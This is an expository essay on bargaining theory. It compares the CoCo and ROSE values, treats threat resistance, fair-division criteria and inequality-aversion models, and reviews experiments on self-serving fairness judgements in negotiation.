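If Bob acquires an option that he doesn't care about and that Alice would pay $1,000 to avoid, the CoCo value lets him demand $500. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, the pseudonymous forum author Diffractor concluded that the solution must drop monotonicity in actions, the axiom that gaining an action never leaves a player worse off. The uniqueness proof starts with the case where Bob can take only his most threatening action, in which Alice would do well to pay him. By monotonicity, he must get at least as much when he has other options too. But Alice may be willing to pay someone who, through no choice of their own, can only harm her, and still refuse to pay someone who could easily do something else. Similarly, in the game of chicken, other drivers will swerve for a car that was built without a steering wheel, so adding one makes its driver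 worse off.

Kalai and Kalai defend the axiom with an example of two neighbours who share a lawn. If only one waters it, that neighbour gets 1 and the other gets 5. If both or neither water it, they get nothing. The CoCo value is (3, 3), so one neighbour waters and the other pays her 2. Suppose the second neighbour's sprinkler breaks. Without a payment, the first would still water rather than let the lawn die, and the outcome would be (1, 5). The neighbour who can't water would get more than the one who can, so both would have a reason to break their own sprinklers first. Under the CoCo value, they still get 3 each.

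The second neighbour might reply that he can walk away and wait for her to water. Kalai and Kalai answer that she can walk away too, after giving her gardener irrevocable orders to water only if the neighbour pays $4. They also concede that if she owns the lawn and he only enjoys the view, (1, 5) may be the more reasonable outcome. The payoffs are the same in both versions, so any rule based only on payoffs must give the same outcome in both.

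Diffractor's first replacement for the CoCo value let the players fall back only on a correlated equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, a shared random signal tells each player what to do, and neither can gain by disobeying, like drivers at a traffic light. Bob could no longer threaten (−100, 10), because if talks failed he would rather take 41. But most games have many correlated equilibria, so the players would have to bargain over which one to use. A commenter also questioned whether the harmful fallback is irrational, since an agent that chooses its whole policy in advance might well commit to it in order to get better deals.

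A criterion that resists threats also has to be continuous, so that small changes in preferences have only small effects. In the game where Alice can only pay, a simpler fix is to start from Bob's favourite option and split the remaining gain evenly. This gives him 50.5 with or without the harmful option, which is worth 10 to him. But if that option were worth 41.01 to him, it would become his favourite, and an even split from (−100, 41.01) would give him about 100.5. He would gain about $50 by preferring the harmful option to his previous favourite by one cent.

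### The ROSE value when only one side can act

In 2022, Diffractor proposed the ROSE value, short for "random-order surplus extraction". In the game where Alice can only pay, she pays Bob just enough to make the option with the largest total payoff as good for him as his favourite. Bob chooses (30, 30), Alice pays him 11, and they end up with (19, 41). The harmful option (−100, 10) doesn't affect this result, but if it were worth 41.01 to Bob, he would get 41.01.

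Diffractor proved that in games of this kind, no other value satisfies five axioms. Pareto optimality and redundancy invariance are as before, and the other three are:

- Maximin dominance: each player gets at least its maximin value.
- Monotonicity for Bob: Bob never gains by losing options. The axiom doesn't mention Alice, who has no actions except payment.
- Threat resistance: suppose Bob gets buttons that destroy any amount of either player's payoff, which he can press alongside any option at no cost. The value stays the same.

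The proof starts from an easier game and changes it step by step into the real one:

1. Let Bob's only options be (19, 41) and (30, 30). Alice is sure of at least 19 and Bob can secure 41. The total can't exceed 60, so the value must be (19, 41).
2. Give Bob the destructive buttons. By threat resistance, the value is still (19, 41).
3. Add the options (0, 41) and (−100, 10). Bob could already produce the first by choosing (19, 41) and destroying 19 of Alice's payoff, and the second by destroying 119 of hers and 31 of his own. Both are redundant, so the value stays the same.
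4. Take away the buttons and the option (19, 41). Bob has only lost options, so he can't get more than 41. He can still secure 41 by choosing (0, 41), so he gets exactly that. The largest total is still 60, which leaves 19 for Alice.

This leaves the original game with the harmful option added. The argument works for any set of options Bob might have, because he can press the buttons to imitate anything that is worse for Alice than her ROSE value.

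Protecting Alice against people who acquire weapons leaves Bob with none of the 19 units they gain by cooperating. The ROSE value also has the flaw that Kalai and Kalai warned about, because it rewards people for making themselves useless. The two neighbours get (3, 3) while both sprinklers work, but (1, 5) once the second neighbour's breaks, so he gains 2 by breaking it.

### When both sides can act

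With two active players, it is no longer clear who is threatening whom. In the game of chicken, each driver can commit to going straight and regard the other's refusal to swerve as a threat to ignore. If both do this, they crash. Diffractor's solution is to imagine two games, with a different player moving first in each, and average the results.

Kalai and Kalai's example of two hot-dog sellers shows how this works. The sellers, here called Erin and Frank, each choose between the airport and the beach. If they choose the same place, they share its customers. The table gives their daily profits, with Erin's first.

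| | Frank at the airport | Frank at the beach |
|---|---|---|
| Erin at the airport | (20, 40) | (40, 200) |
| Erin at the beach | (100, 80) | (50, 100) |

When Erin moves first, the imaginary game goes as follows:

1. Erin commits to the beach. Frank's best reply is to go there too, which earns him 100.
2. If he went to the airport instead, their total would be 180. Erin pays him 20 to do so. He still gets 100 and she gets 80, which is the most she can obtain this way.
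3. Frank then suggests the best arrangement overall, with Erin at the airport and himself at the beach, for a total of 240. He guarantees Erin her 80 and keeps 160.

When Frank moves first, he commits to the beach. Erin could earn 50 by joining him, so he pays her 10 to go to the airport, which leaves her with 50 and him with 190. The ROSE value is the average of (80, 160) and (50, 190), which is (65, 175).

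In general, let S₁ be the most that player 1 can extract by moving first. For each strategy player 1 might commit to, we take the largest total that player 2's reply could produce and subtract the most that player 2 could get by replying selfishly. S₁ is the largest such difference, and S₂ is the same quantity for player 2. Player 1's ROSE value is

T/2 + (S₁ − S₂)/2

The ROSE value uses the same formula as the CoCo value, except that it compares what the players can extract from each other instead of how far each can get ahead. Suppose Erin finds a way to destroy 60 of Frank's profit wherever he goes. The CoCo value moves from (95, 145) to (125, 115). But carrying out the threat would reduce both the total and Frank's selfish payoff by 60, so the difference between them, which is what Erin can extract, doesn't change. The ROSE value remains (65, 175).

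In these games, the player who moves second maximises its own payoff. A cleverer second player would announce a policy that rewards or punishes the first player's choice, the first player would announce a policy about policies, and so on. Diffractor argues that at every higher level, both players end up threatening as much harm as they can unless the other gives in. Stopping at the lowest level is a choice to exclude extortion. The second player sees only the probabilities of the first player's moves, not the move it actually makes, because otherwise a player could get less than its maximin value in games where being unpredictable helps.

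The ROSE value can also be interpreted using Yudkowsky's policy of capping the opponent's payoff at what seems fair. Erin caps Frank at the 160 he would get if she moved first, which she says is his fair payoff. Frank caps Erin at the 50 she would get if he moved first. The result is (50, 160), the same as Armstrong's variant would give two such self-serving players. This leaves 30 of the possible 240 unused, which they split evenly to reach (65, 175). On this interpretation, the ROSE value assumes that both players have biased standards and that they agree to split the remainder evenly. Yudkowsky's policy gives no reason for the even split.

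### The ROSE point of a bargaining problem

Without transferable utility, we need an exchange rate between the players' utilities to calculate the ROSE value. The slope of the Pareto frontier at any point gives the rate at which one player's utility can be traded for the other's. We can use that rate to define a currency, calculate the ROSE value as if the players could pay each other in it, and convert the result back into utility. The result usually lies beyond the frontier, so no agreement can achieve it. A ROSE point is a point on the frontier where this calculation gives back the same point.

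In Alice and Bob's usual problem, the frontier runs from (4, 8) to (20, 0), and Alice gains 2 units for each unit Bob gives up. We therefore count each unit of Bob's utility as $2 and each unit of Alice's as $1, so every deal on the frontier is worth $20 in total. If Alice moves first, she takes her maximum of $20 and Bob gets nothing. If Bob moves first, he takes his maximum of 8 units, or $16, and Alice gets $4. The average is $12 for Alice and $8 for Bob, or (12, 4) in the original units.

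At this point, each player is $8 short of its maximum. At the Nash outcome, (10, 5), each player is $10 above the disagreement point. Both rules use the slope of the frontier to find an exchange rate, but the Nash rule equalises gains from the disagreement point, while the ROSE rule equalises losses from each player's maximum. John Harsanyi showed in 1963 that the CoCo value leads to the Nash rule when the exchange rate is found this way. *A coco theory for cooperative bargaining* (2025) proves that the Nash rule is also the only scale-invariant rule that satisfies an axiom modelled on the CoCo value. An agent that rejects the CoCo value because of threats therefore has reason to be wary of the Nash rule too.

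The ROSE point depends on the players' maximums, so the disagreement point matters only if it limits those maximums. The table compares the rules when Bob can make Alice lose 8 units by refusing, and when he has an alternative worth 4 units to him.

| Rule | Disagreement point (0, 0) | Bob can hurt Alice: (−8, 0) | Bob has a good alternative: (0, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | (10, 5) | (6, 7) | (6, 7) |
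| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (11.1, 4.4) | (9.8, 5.1) | (7.2, 6.4) |
| Egalitarian | (6.7, 6.7) | (0, 8) | (4, 8) |
| ROSE | (12, 4) | (12, 4) | (8, 6) |

The Nash rule gives Bob 7 whether he has the weapon or the alternative. Under the ROSE rule, the weapon leaves his payoff at 4, but the alternative raises it to 6. This is because he would walk away from any deal worth more than 12 to Alice, which lowers her maximum from 20 to 12. If Alice and Bob had settled on (12, 4) and then learned that sharks would eat Alice if they disagreed, they would have no reason to change the deal.

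A ROSE point is also never worse for either player than tossing a coin to decide who dictates the outcome, provided that the winner can't push the loser below the disagreement point. In the invented currency, no attainable deal is worth more in total than the ROSE point. So if Alice wins the toss and takes her maximum, Bob gets at most the total minus that maximum, which is what the ROSE calculation gives him when she moves first. The same is true of Alice when Bob wins. In this problem the toss gives either (20, 0) or (4, 8), which averages to (12, 4). The Nash rule has no such guarantee, and here it gives Alice 10, less than the 12 she could expect from the toss.

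Alice can test a proposal by comparing it with the coin toss, and should be suspicious if it is worse for her. The toss also gives neither player a reason to lie about its favorite outcome.

However, the ROSE rule doesn't always pick a single outcome. Suppose the frontier runs in straight lines from (0, 10) through (8, 8) to (10, 0). The ROSE points are then (5, 8.75), (8, 8) and (8.75, 5). All three are at least as good for both players as the coin toss, which is worth (5, 5), but one player may insist on the first and the other on the third.

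Diffractor suggests treating this dispute as a new bargaining problem. Neither player gets less than 5 at any of the three points, so they could agree that each will get 5 if the next round fails. With (5, 5) as the disagreement point, each player's worst ROSE point is worth about 6.9 to them. Another round raises this to 7.6, and the next to 7.8, so in this example the process converges on (8, 8). Harsanyi had a similar idea for problems with several CoCo outcomes.

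A commenter objected that one stubborn player could threaten to destroy everything in any round, even when little was left to argue about. Diffractor replied that if talks fail in the third round, the players still get what they agreed on in the second, which is already close to the frontier. This works only if the players can bind themselves to each interim agreement. Nobody has proved that the process always converges, or determined how it should work with more than two players.

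### What changes with more players

The standard way to divide a gain among many players is the Shapley value. The players join a team one at a time, and each receives the amount by which its arrival increases what the team can get. A player's Shapley value is the average of this amount over all possible joining orders. To use it, we need to know what each team can get when everyone else forms an opposing team. One could find this by treating the two teams as two large players and using the two-player ROSE value.

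Diffractor shows why this fails with the example of a bomb that will destroy a shared house unless someone puts a dollar into it. We treat the bomb as a player whose payoff, not counting any payment, is 0 if it explodes and −1 if it doesn't. Two residents each value the house at $100, so they should clearly pay the dollar.

If the bomb joins after one resident and before the other, it reduces its team's payoff by $1, because its own team now has to pay to keep it from exploding, instead of the opposing team. If it joins first or last, its arrival changes nothing. Its Shapley value is therefore −1/3, so the residents pay it only 67 cents. It can get 0 by exploding, which is better than −1/3, so it explodes. With nine residents, the residents would pay it only 20 cents.

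In the actual definition of the ROSE value for many players, the players move in a random order instead of being divided into two teams. The first player gives the second just enough to join an alliance, and the two do the same with the third, always taking into account what later players will demand. Each player's payoff is the most that the players up to and including it can extract, minus the most that the players before it could. A player's ROSE value is its average payoff over all orders.

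In the house, the bomb gets its full dollar in every order and one resident pays it, so each resident pays 50 cents on average. Diffractor proved that the ROSE value gives players at least their maximin value and at most the best payoff they could get without side payments. It also treats identical players alike, and small changes in the payoffs can't cause large changes in the result. The last property matters when two agents honestly apply the same criterion but estimate the payoffs slightly differently.

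### Threats that still pay

The destructive buttons in the threat-resistance axiom are unconditional, meaning that each does the same damage whatever its target chooses. A conditional threat does more damage if the target makes a particular choice. To compare them, suppose Bob can choose (10, 60), which he prefers, or (30, 20), which Alice prefers. At first Alice can only pay him, and then she gains various ways to destroy part of his payoff.

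| Alice's new power | CoCo value | ROSE value |
|---|---|---|
| None | (10, 60) | (10, 60) |
| Destroy 60, whatever Bob chooses | (40, 30) | (10, 60) |
| Destroy 1,000, whatever Bob chooses | (510, −440) | (10, 60) |
| Destroy 60 only if Bob chooses his favourite | (40, 30) | (20, 50) |
| Destroy 1,000 only if Bob chooses his favourite | (40, 30) | (20, 50) |

With the conditional threat, Alice can move first and commit to punishing Bob if he chooses his favourite option. His best reply would be to choose hers, which would give her 30, so he offers her 30 to drop the threat and keeps 40 of the total of 70. When Bob moves first, they get (10, 60) as before, so the average is (20, 50). The threat raises Alice's average by 10 without increasing the total.

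Making the conditional threat harsher doesn't help her any further. Her gain depends on how much she would get from Bob's compliance, not on how much she could hurt him. When she moves first, her payoff can't exceed her best payoff in the game without side payments. If both players developed perfect conditional threats, each would get its favourite outcome when moving first, and the result would be close to the coin toss between dictators.

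It isn't obvious that a criterion should resist every conditional threat. One commenter imagined that a thief could break into his home and take his gold, but that he could defend it and make the theft much worse for the thief. Formally, his defence is a conditional threat, because it hurts the thief only if the thief tries to steal. A criterion that ignored it would favour the thief. Under the ROSE value, the thief can use the gold if he has a better use for it, but he must pay the owner what the owner could have made from it. The commenter thought this was fine, and argued more generally that a player who would gain $10 from an action should be able to ask $10 for not taking it.

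A threat to punish refusal can also be hard to distinguish from an offer to reward agreement, because the difference depends on what would have happened otherwise. This is the same gap as in the story of the lawn. To decide whether Alice's defence of her gold is a threat, we need to know that the gold is hers, and a table of payoffs doesn't include that information.

### The baker's sunk costs

Another commenter imagined that Bob has already baked some bread and can either give it to Alice or throw it away. Since he has no use for it, under the ROSE value Alice pays him only a cent. The commenter asked how an honest baker could make a living.

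The same commenter suggested that Bob should phone Alice before he bakes. If the ingredients cost $1, he won't bake for less, so Alice commits to paying $1.01. If there is only a 50% chance that she will want bread, she can commit to paying $1.01 in any case, or $2.02 only if she turns out to want it. The calculation gets harder if she might want the bread a lot or only a little, because each possible future Alice would like the others to cover more of the cost. The ROSE value can therefore protect investments if people bargain early enough, but Bob still profits by only a cent.

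How much the seller gets also depends on how we describe the sale. Suppose the seller values an item at $5 and the buyer values it at $13. If the seller alone decides whether to hand it over and the buyer can only pay, the ROSE value sets the price at $5. If both must agree on a price, the sale is a bargaining problem. A seller moving first would demand $13 and a buyer moving first would offer $5, so the ROSE value sets the price at the midpoint, $9. Both descriptions fit an ordinary shop. An agent that adopts the ROSE value as its fairness criterion must still decide which actions each party can take, and a self-serving agent will choose the description that favors it.

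### What remains unproved

Diffractor doesn't claim that the ROSE value is the final answer. The uniqueness proof covers only games in which one side can only pay the other. A similar proof works when both sides can act, but it requires axioms that Diffractor finds too unnatural to be satisfying.

It is also uncertain whether every game without transferable utility has a ROSE point. Diffractor proved a general existence theorem for solutions that use an invented currency, but the ROSE value fails one of its conditions. The theorem requires a player's value to remain positive as the exchange rate makes the player's own utility worthless, as long as the player can still do small favours for others. Under the ROSE value, the others pay only the minimum needed to obtain those favours, and this minimum shrinks to zero. Diffractor hopes to repair the proof.

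The CoCo value has two practical advantages over the ROSE value. Kalai and Kalai show that a computer can calculate it efficiently for two players with complete information, and they extend it to players with private information. Diffractor lists an efficient method for the ROSE value and an extension to private information as open problems.

In the comments, Diffractor announced a candidate that resisted threats much better, then found that it was still vulnerable to conditional threats. Diffractor wrote that a second candidate "provably evades" this problem but needed a lot more work. Diffractor doesn't seem to have published either one. Diffractor's later posts up to December 2024 were about other subjects, mainly decision theory, and the series listed on Diffractor's profile in September 2025 didn't include a successor to the ROSE value.

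## Criteria an agent can apply by its own judgement

To find its ROSE value, an agent has to work out what each player could extract from the others. Some criteria require much less, because an agent can apply them by judging its share by its own tastes, without knowing how much anyone else wants anything. The best known come from fair division, the study of how to divide goods among people who value them differently. According to Endriss (2010), in *Lecture Notes on Fair Division*, the Polish mathematicians Banach, Knaster and Steinhaus were the first, in the 1940s, to see cake sharing as a serious mathematical problem.

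### Half of the cake by one's own measure

A division among n agents is proportional if each agent holds at least 1/n of the whole by its own valuation. It is envy-free if no agent prefers another's share to its own. If the values of the pieces add up, every envy-free division is also proportional, because an agent that values no share above its own must value its own at 1/n or more. A proportional division is always envy-free with two agents, but not always with three. For example, an agent that values the three shares at 34%, 50% and 16% of the whole, and holds the first, has more than a third but envies the agent holding the second.

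Two people can guarantee themselves a proportional division of a cake if one cuts it and the other chooses a piece. Suppose Grace and Henry share a cake that is half chocolate and half vanilla, and each assigns 100 points across the two halves. Grace gives 80 points to the chocolate half and 20 to the vanilla, while Henry gives 40 to the chocolate and 60 to the vanilla.

If Grace cuts, she can put 5/8 of the chocolate in one piece and everything else in the other. Each piece is worth 50 to her, so she gets 50 whichever one Henry takes. He values the pieces at 25 and 75, so he takes the one worth 75 to him. However Grace cuts, Henry can also get at least 50, because the two pieces add up to 100 for him and so at least one is worth 50 or more.

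These guarantees hold even if the other person is spiteful, mistaken, or lying about their tastes. They don't compare Grace's points with Henry's, and tripling all of Henry's numbers would change nothing. The criterion "I hold at least half by my own measure" therefore does well on the demands that Garrabrant's examples suggested. Each player can always satisfy it, it doesn't depend on the scale of anyone's utility, and two players who both apply it lose nothing when they meet.

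But it leaves a lot undecided. If Henry cuts instead, he can put 5/6 of the vanilla in one piece and the rest of the cake in the other. Both pieces are worth 50 to him, and Grace takes the one with the chocolate, which is worth 83.3 to her. With Grace's points first, the outcome is (50, 75) if she cuts and (83.3, 50) if he does. Both outcomes are on the Pareto frontier, as are many between them, and all of them give each player at least half, so Grace and Henry can still disagree about who should cut.

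Grace also has a reason to gamble if she knows Henry's tastes. She can put all the chocolate and 16% of the vanilla in one piece, which he values at 49.6, and leave the remaining vanilla, which he values at 50.4, as the other. He takes the vanilla and she gets 83.2. If she has misjudged him and he takes the chocolate, she is left with 16.8. A well-informed player can therefore claim most of the surplus, even though the method protects a cautious one.

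### Why the guarantee fails in other games

Endriss notes that most fairness criteria apply to any kind of agreement, but that proportionality and envy-freeness require bundles of goods. Researchers who study fair division also usually assume that an agent cares only about the goods it receives. But in the prisoner's dilemma, Carol's payoff depends directly on whether Dave cooperates. They have no goods to divide, so she has no share she could swap for his.

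We can try to translate proportionality into a bargaining problem by giving each agent at least half of its aspiration. Alice and Bob have aspirations of 20 and 8, so she should get at least 10 and he should get at least 4. This is feasible, since tossing a coin between (20, 0) and (0, 8) gives them (10, 4) on average. The criterion also narrows the frontier to the stretch from (10, 5) to (12, 4). But neither agent can secure half alone. Grace can count on half of the cake because the cake already exists and the procedure gives all of it out. Alice and Bob gain only if they agree, so if Bob refuses, Alice gets nothing, whatever she thinks half would be.

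Envy-freeness fails in a different way, because it can permit every deal the parties are arguing about. Suppose a seller values an item at $100, a buyer values it at $200, and they trade at a price in between. The seller prefers the money to the item because the price is above $100, and the buyer prefers the item to the money because the price is below $200. Neither envies the other's side of the exchange at any price from $100 to $200.

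Both criteria also assume that the agents have equal claims. If Grace baked the cake from her own ingredients, few people would think that Henry had a right to half of it. Likewise, Kalai and Kalai accepted a different outcome for the neighbours with the shared lawn if one neighbour owned the lawn. Fair division starts after somebody has settled what is to be divided and who is entitled to a part, and much of the disagreement between bargainers is about those two questions.

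### Preferences that include a dislike of inequality

Another approach builds fairness into the agent's preferences. The agent then needs no separate criterion, because its own preferences lead it to reject unfair offers. Economists call preferences other-regarding if they cover other people's money as well as one's own. EconPort's *Fairness*, a handbook page on experimental economics, distinguishes other-regarding preferences that depend on how the other person has behaved from those that don't, such as a dislike of inequality.

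The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt gave the dislike of inequality its standard form in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999). If a person receives x and the other receives y, the person's utility is

x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)

The number α measures how much the person minds having less than the other, and β how much they mind having more. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at most α and lies between 0 and 1. Someone with α = 1 dislikes being a dollar behind as much as losing a dollar.

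In the ultimatum game, this function determines which offers a responder will refuse. Let the sum be 1 and the offer s, which is less than half. The responder would receive s and the proposer 1 − s, so the responder would be 1 − 2s behind. Accepting gives the responder s − α(1 − 2s), and refusing gives 0. Accepting is at least as good if s(1 + 2α) ≥ α, so the smallest acceptable share is

α/(1 + 2α)

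| α | Smallest acceptable share | What the proposer can keep out of $10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | $10.00 |
| 1/3 | 20% | $8.00 |
| 1 | 33.3% | $6.67 |
| 2 | 40% | $6.00 |
| 4 | 44.4% | $5.56 |

People behave roughly as though they had such preferences. Camerer (1997), in *Progress in Behavioral Game Theory*, reports that responders in dozens of studies refused offers below 20% about half the time, and that proposers typically offered 40–50%. Experimenters found the same pattern in several countries with stakes of up to two months' wages. By Fehr and Schmidt's formula, anyone who refuses an offer of 20% has an α above 1/3.

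The formula is attractive as a fairness criterion because it limits what a responder can gain by exaggerating α, since the smallest acceptable share never exceeds half. It also rules out the worst offers, but a proposer who knows the true α still earns the most by offering the smallest acceptable share. If α is 1, that share is a third, and the proposer keeps $6.67. If the responder instead followed Yudkowsky's random policy, with an equal split as the standard, they would accept the same offer slightly less than 75% of the time, and the proposer would expect slightly less than $5.

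It also leaves a range of deals to bargain over. If both players have an α of 1, each will accept any share of at least a third, so every split between 1/3 and 2/3 is acceptable to both. And the formula subtracts one person's money from another's, which makes sense only if a dollar matters equally to both. Nalebuff and the much larger company he bargained with disagreed about whether a dollar mattered equally to them.

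### Kindness and Rabin's equitable payoff

People also care how an unequal division came about. Camerer cites a 1995 experiment by Blount, in which responders accepted uneven offers more readily when the offers were chosen at random than when they came from a proposer who stood to gain. Fehr and Schmidt's function can't account for this, because it depends only on the final amounts.

Matthew Rabin's model of 1993 makes the response depend on intentions. It needs a standard for whether someone has been kind, which Rabin calls the equitable payoff. A player works it out as follows:

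1. It takes the action it expects from the other player as given, and lists the pairs of payoffs it could bring about in reply.
2. It removes any pair that another pair on the list improves on for one player without harming the other.
3. It finds the other player's highest and lowest payoffs among the remaining pairs. The equitable payoff is the midpoint between them.

A player is kind if it gives the other more than the equitable payoff, and unkind if it gives less. Rabin measures kindness by dividing the difference between the actual and equitable payoffs by the gap between the best and worst payoffs the player could have given the other, this time including the pairs removed in step 2. Each player then maximises its own material payoff plus a second term, which is the other's kindness multiplied by one plus its own kindness. The second term is higher when a player returns kindness with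 kindness and unkindness with unkindness.

In a prisoner's dilemma from Camerer's article, both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. If Dave cooperates, Carol can give him 3 or 0, so his equitable payoff is 1.5. Her kindness is (3 − 1.5)/3 = 0.5 if she cooperates and −0.5 if she defects. If Dave cooperates because he expects her to, his kindness is also 0.5. Counting kindness, Carol then gets 3 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.5) = 3.75 from cooperating and 5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 5.25 from defecting, so she defects. If all the material payoffs were a fifth as large, she would get 1.35 from cooperating and 1.25 from defecting, so she would cooperate. Kindness is a ratio, so it stays the same as the stakes shrink and matters more relative to the material payoffs.

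The equitable payoff compares Dave's payoff only with other payoffs Dave could have had, so unlike Fehr and Schmidt's comparison, it needs no common scale for the two players. But units matter again when Rabin adds kindness to material payoffs, because the result then depends on how large the numbers for Carol's payoffs are.

We can also use the midpoint of each player's payoff range alone as a criterion. On Alice and Bob's frontier, her payoff runs from 4 to 20 and his from 0 to 8, so the midpoints are 12 and 4. These match their ROSE point, but the match depends on the frontier being a straight line. On the bent frontier from (0, 10) through (8, 8) to (10, 0), the midpoints are (5, 5), although both players could get 8.

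A more serious flaw is that threats can distort the equitable payoff. Suppose a player can bring about either (5, 5) or (6, 2), where the player's own payoff comes first. The other player's equitable payoff is 3.5, so choosing (6, 2) is unkind. Adding the option (5.9, −100) changes nothing, because (6, 2) is better for both players, so step 2 removes the new option. But if the harmful option gave the player 6.01 instead, it would survive step 2 and lower the equitable payoff to −47.5, and choosing (6, 2) would count as a great kindness. Diffractor had rejected one simple replacement for the CoCo value because of a similar jump.

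Players who return unkindness can also harm each other badly. Camerer notes that the game of chicken has one equilibrium in which both players swerve out of politeness and another in which both go straight, because each would rather crash than give way to someone who is trying to hurt them. In a 1994 experiment he cites, these two outcomes made up 60% of the later observations. The two outcomes in which exactly one player gives way, as purely self-interested players would, made up only 12%.

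Fehr and Schmidt's model and Rabin's are both meant to describe what people do. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, α measures how much a person dislikes getting less than others. Economists estimate α from the offers people refuse, so the estimate doesn't show whether refusing was right. An agent with an α of 0 would conclude that no offer is unfair, and an agent that can choose its own α would still have to decide what is fair.

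### People judging their own case

An agent applying any of these criteria has to judge its own situation, and people's judgements of their own situation tend to favour themselves even when they have no reason to lie. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes a 1979 study in which Messick and Sentis told participants that one person had worked 7 hours and been paid $25, and asked what another person who had worked 10 hours should be paid. Participants cast as the longer worker said $35.24 on average, and those cast as the shorter worker said $30.29. The first figure is close to equal hourly pay ($35.71), while the second is about halfway between that and equal total pay ($25).

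A more elaborate series of experiments used a lawsuit. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes the version that Babcock, Loewenstein and two colleagues published as *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). A motorcyclist sues a car driver for $100,000 after a collision. Two participants, one for each side, read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case and know that a judge has read them too. Each privately states what a neutral third party would consider a fair settlement and guesses what the judge awarded. A guess within $5,000 of the actual award earns a bonus.

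They then have 30 minutes to settle, in six rounds of simultaneous bids. Each failed round except the last costs each side $5,000 in legal fees. If they never agree, the judge's award of $30,560 applies, and each side has paid $25,000 in fees. The experimenters converted these sums into real money at $1 for every $10,000.

The only thing the experimenters varied was when participants learned which side they were on. Some learned before reading the testimony, and others learned just before the negotiation, after they had read it and given their estimates. Pairs who knew their sides from the start reached agreement less often. Autor adds that the timing no longer seems to matter once the analysis controls for differences in the two sides' perceptions. This suggests that people read the evidence in a way that suits their side, and that this prevents agreement.

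In related experiments, the plaintiffs' guesses at the award were almost twice as large as the defendants'. Babcock and colleagues then tested a remedy on 49 pairs of business students, all of whom knew their roles from the start. They told half the pairs that litigants often overlook weaknesses in their own case, and asked them to list the weaknesses in theirs before negotiating.

| | No list | Listed own weaknesses |
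|---|---|---|
| Average gap between the two sides' guesses | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average number of rounds to settle | 4.1 | 2.4 |

A plaintiff who expects a large award has a reason to refuse a small settlement even without any view about fairness, because the expected award is part of the disagreement point. But mistaken expectations can't easily explain the whole result. In the ten pairs that never settled, the two sides' expected awards differed by $41,800 on average. At the start, failing to agree would cost them $50,000 in combined fees, so a typical pair in this group had possible deals that both sides should have preferred to going before the judge. They held out, for reasons of fairness or tactics, until most of the fees were spent.

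In *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) simulated a wage dispute and found that strikes lasted longer the more the two negotiators' judgements of a fair outcome favoured their own sides. Background information about the dispute increased this bias, as did giving the sides different strike costs. An agent that studies a complicated case more closely may therefore only become more convinced that fairness favours its own side. By contrast, when the payoffs are simple and everyone can see them, people who bargain face to face nearly always find an efficient deal. McAdams (1998) reports that 23 of 24 pairs did so in an experiment by Hoffman and Spitzer where both players had the full list of payoffs.

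Evidence from outside the laboratory supports the same conclusion but is harder to interpret. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a study of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, in which representatives of each side listed the other districts they considered comparable. Autor warns that the answers may have been strategic and that other factors could account for the results. Practising lawyers also make predictions that favour their clients, but Spamann (2024) notes that lawyers partly choose which side to work for.

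Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. Participants who knew their roles before reading again settled less often, but the effect was substantially smaller, and a Bayesian analysis favoured the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still call the replication successful, and they found that how participants weighed the legal arguments accounted for the whole effect of knowing one's role. The direction of the bias seems fairly secure, but the large differences in the early experiments are a poor guide to its usual size.

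The bias persists after people have given up the role and have no motive left to distort anything, so it doesn't seem to be a bargaining trick. Spamann prefers the name "role-induced bias" for this reason. Warnings don't remove the bias. When Babcock and Loewenstein told participants about it, the participants expected their opponents to show it but seemed to think they were immune themselves.

Disagreement over each player's contribution has similar effects. Colzani and Santos-Pinto (2021), in *Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?*, had pairs bargain over a sum that depended on their relative performance in a task. They made the task easy for some and hard for others to change how well people thought they had done compared with their partners. Bargaining failed more than three times as often after the easy task as after the hard one.

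Kohnz (2006), in *Self-Serving Biases in Bargaining*, adds biased views of fairness to the dislike of inequality and attributes breakdowns in ultimatum bargaining to naive proposers, who don't understand the bias. Suppose, for example, that a responder minds each dollar of shortfall from a fair share twice as much as losing a dollar, as Fehr and Schmidt's formula implies when α is 1 and the fair share is half. A responder who thinks 60% is fair will reject anything below 40%. A proposer who assumes they both consider 50% fair will offer a third, and the responder will refuse.

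### Disagreement about principles

Even without self-serving bias, people would have different ideas of fairness. Cappelen, Hole and colleagues studied these ideas in an experiment with Norwegian students, reported in *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals* (2007). Each participant chose how much money to invest and received a randomly assigned rate of return. The experimenters then paired the participants and asked each to propose a division of what the two had produced together. Neither could refuse the other's proposal, so fear of rejection couldn't affect what they proposed.

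Cappelen and colleagues distinguished three ideals. Strict egalitarians favour equal shares whatever each person invested. Liberal egalitarians hold people responsible for their investment but not for their luck, so they divide the total in proportion to the amounts invested. Libertarians let each person keep what they produced. Suppose Irene invests 200 at a return of 4 and Leo invests 100 at a return of 2, so she produces 800 and he produces 200. The ideals then give:

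| Ideal | Irene | Leo |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 500 | 500 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 667 | 333 |
| Libertarian | 800 | 200 |

People rarely act on their ideal alone, since most also want money for themselves. Cappelen and colleagues therefore estimated both the share of people holding each ideal and the weight people gave to fairness. Roughly two in five participants were strict egalitarians, nearly as many were liberal egalitarians, and about one in five were libertarians, so two people matched at random would hold different ideals almost two-thirds of the time. The estimates show that no single ideal was dominant in this group, but they are a much weaker guide to the proportions elsewhere because they come from one group of students and a list of only three ideals.

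Such a disagreement wastes a lot under Yudkowsky's method. Suppose Irene, a libertarian, and Leo, a strict egalitarian, bargain over the 1,000. With no penalty, as in Armstrong's variant, Irene gets 500 and Leo 200, so they waste 300 even though neither has exaggerated anything. With a penalty of 0.1, Irene gets about 467 and Leo 167, and they waste 367.

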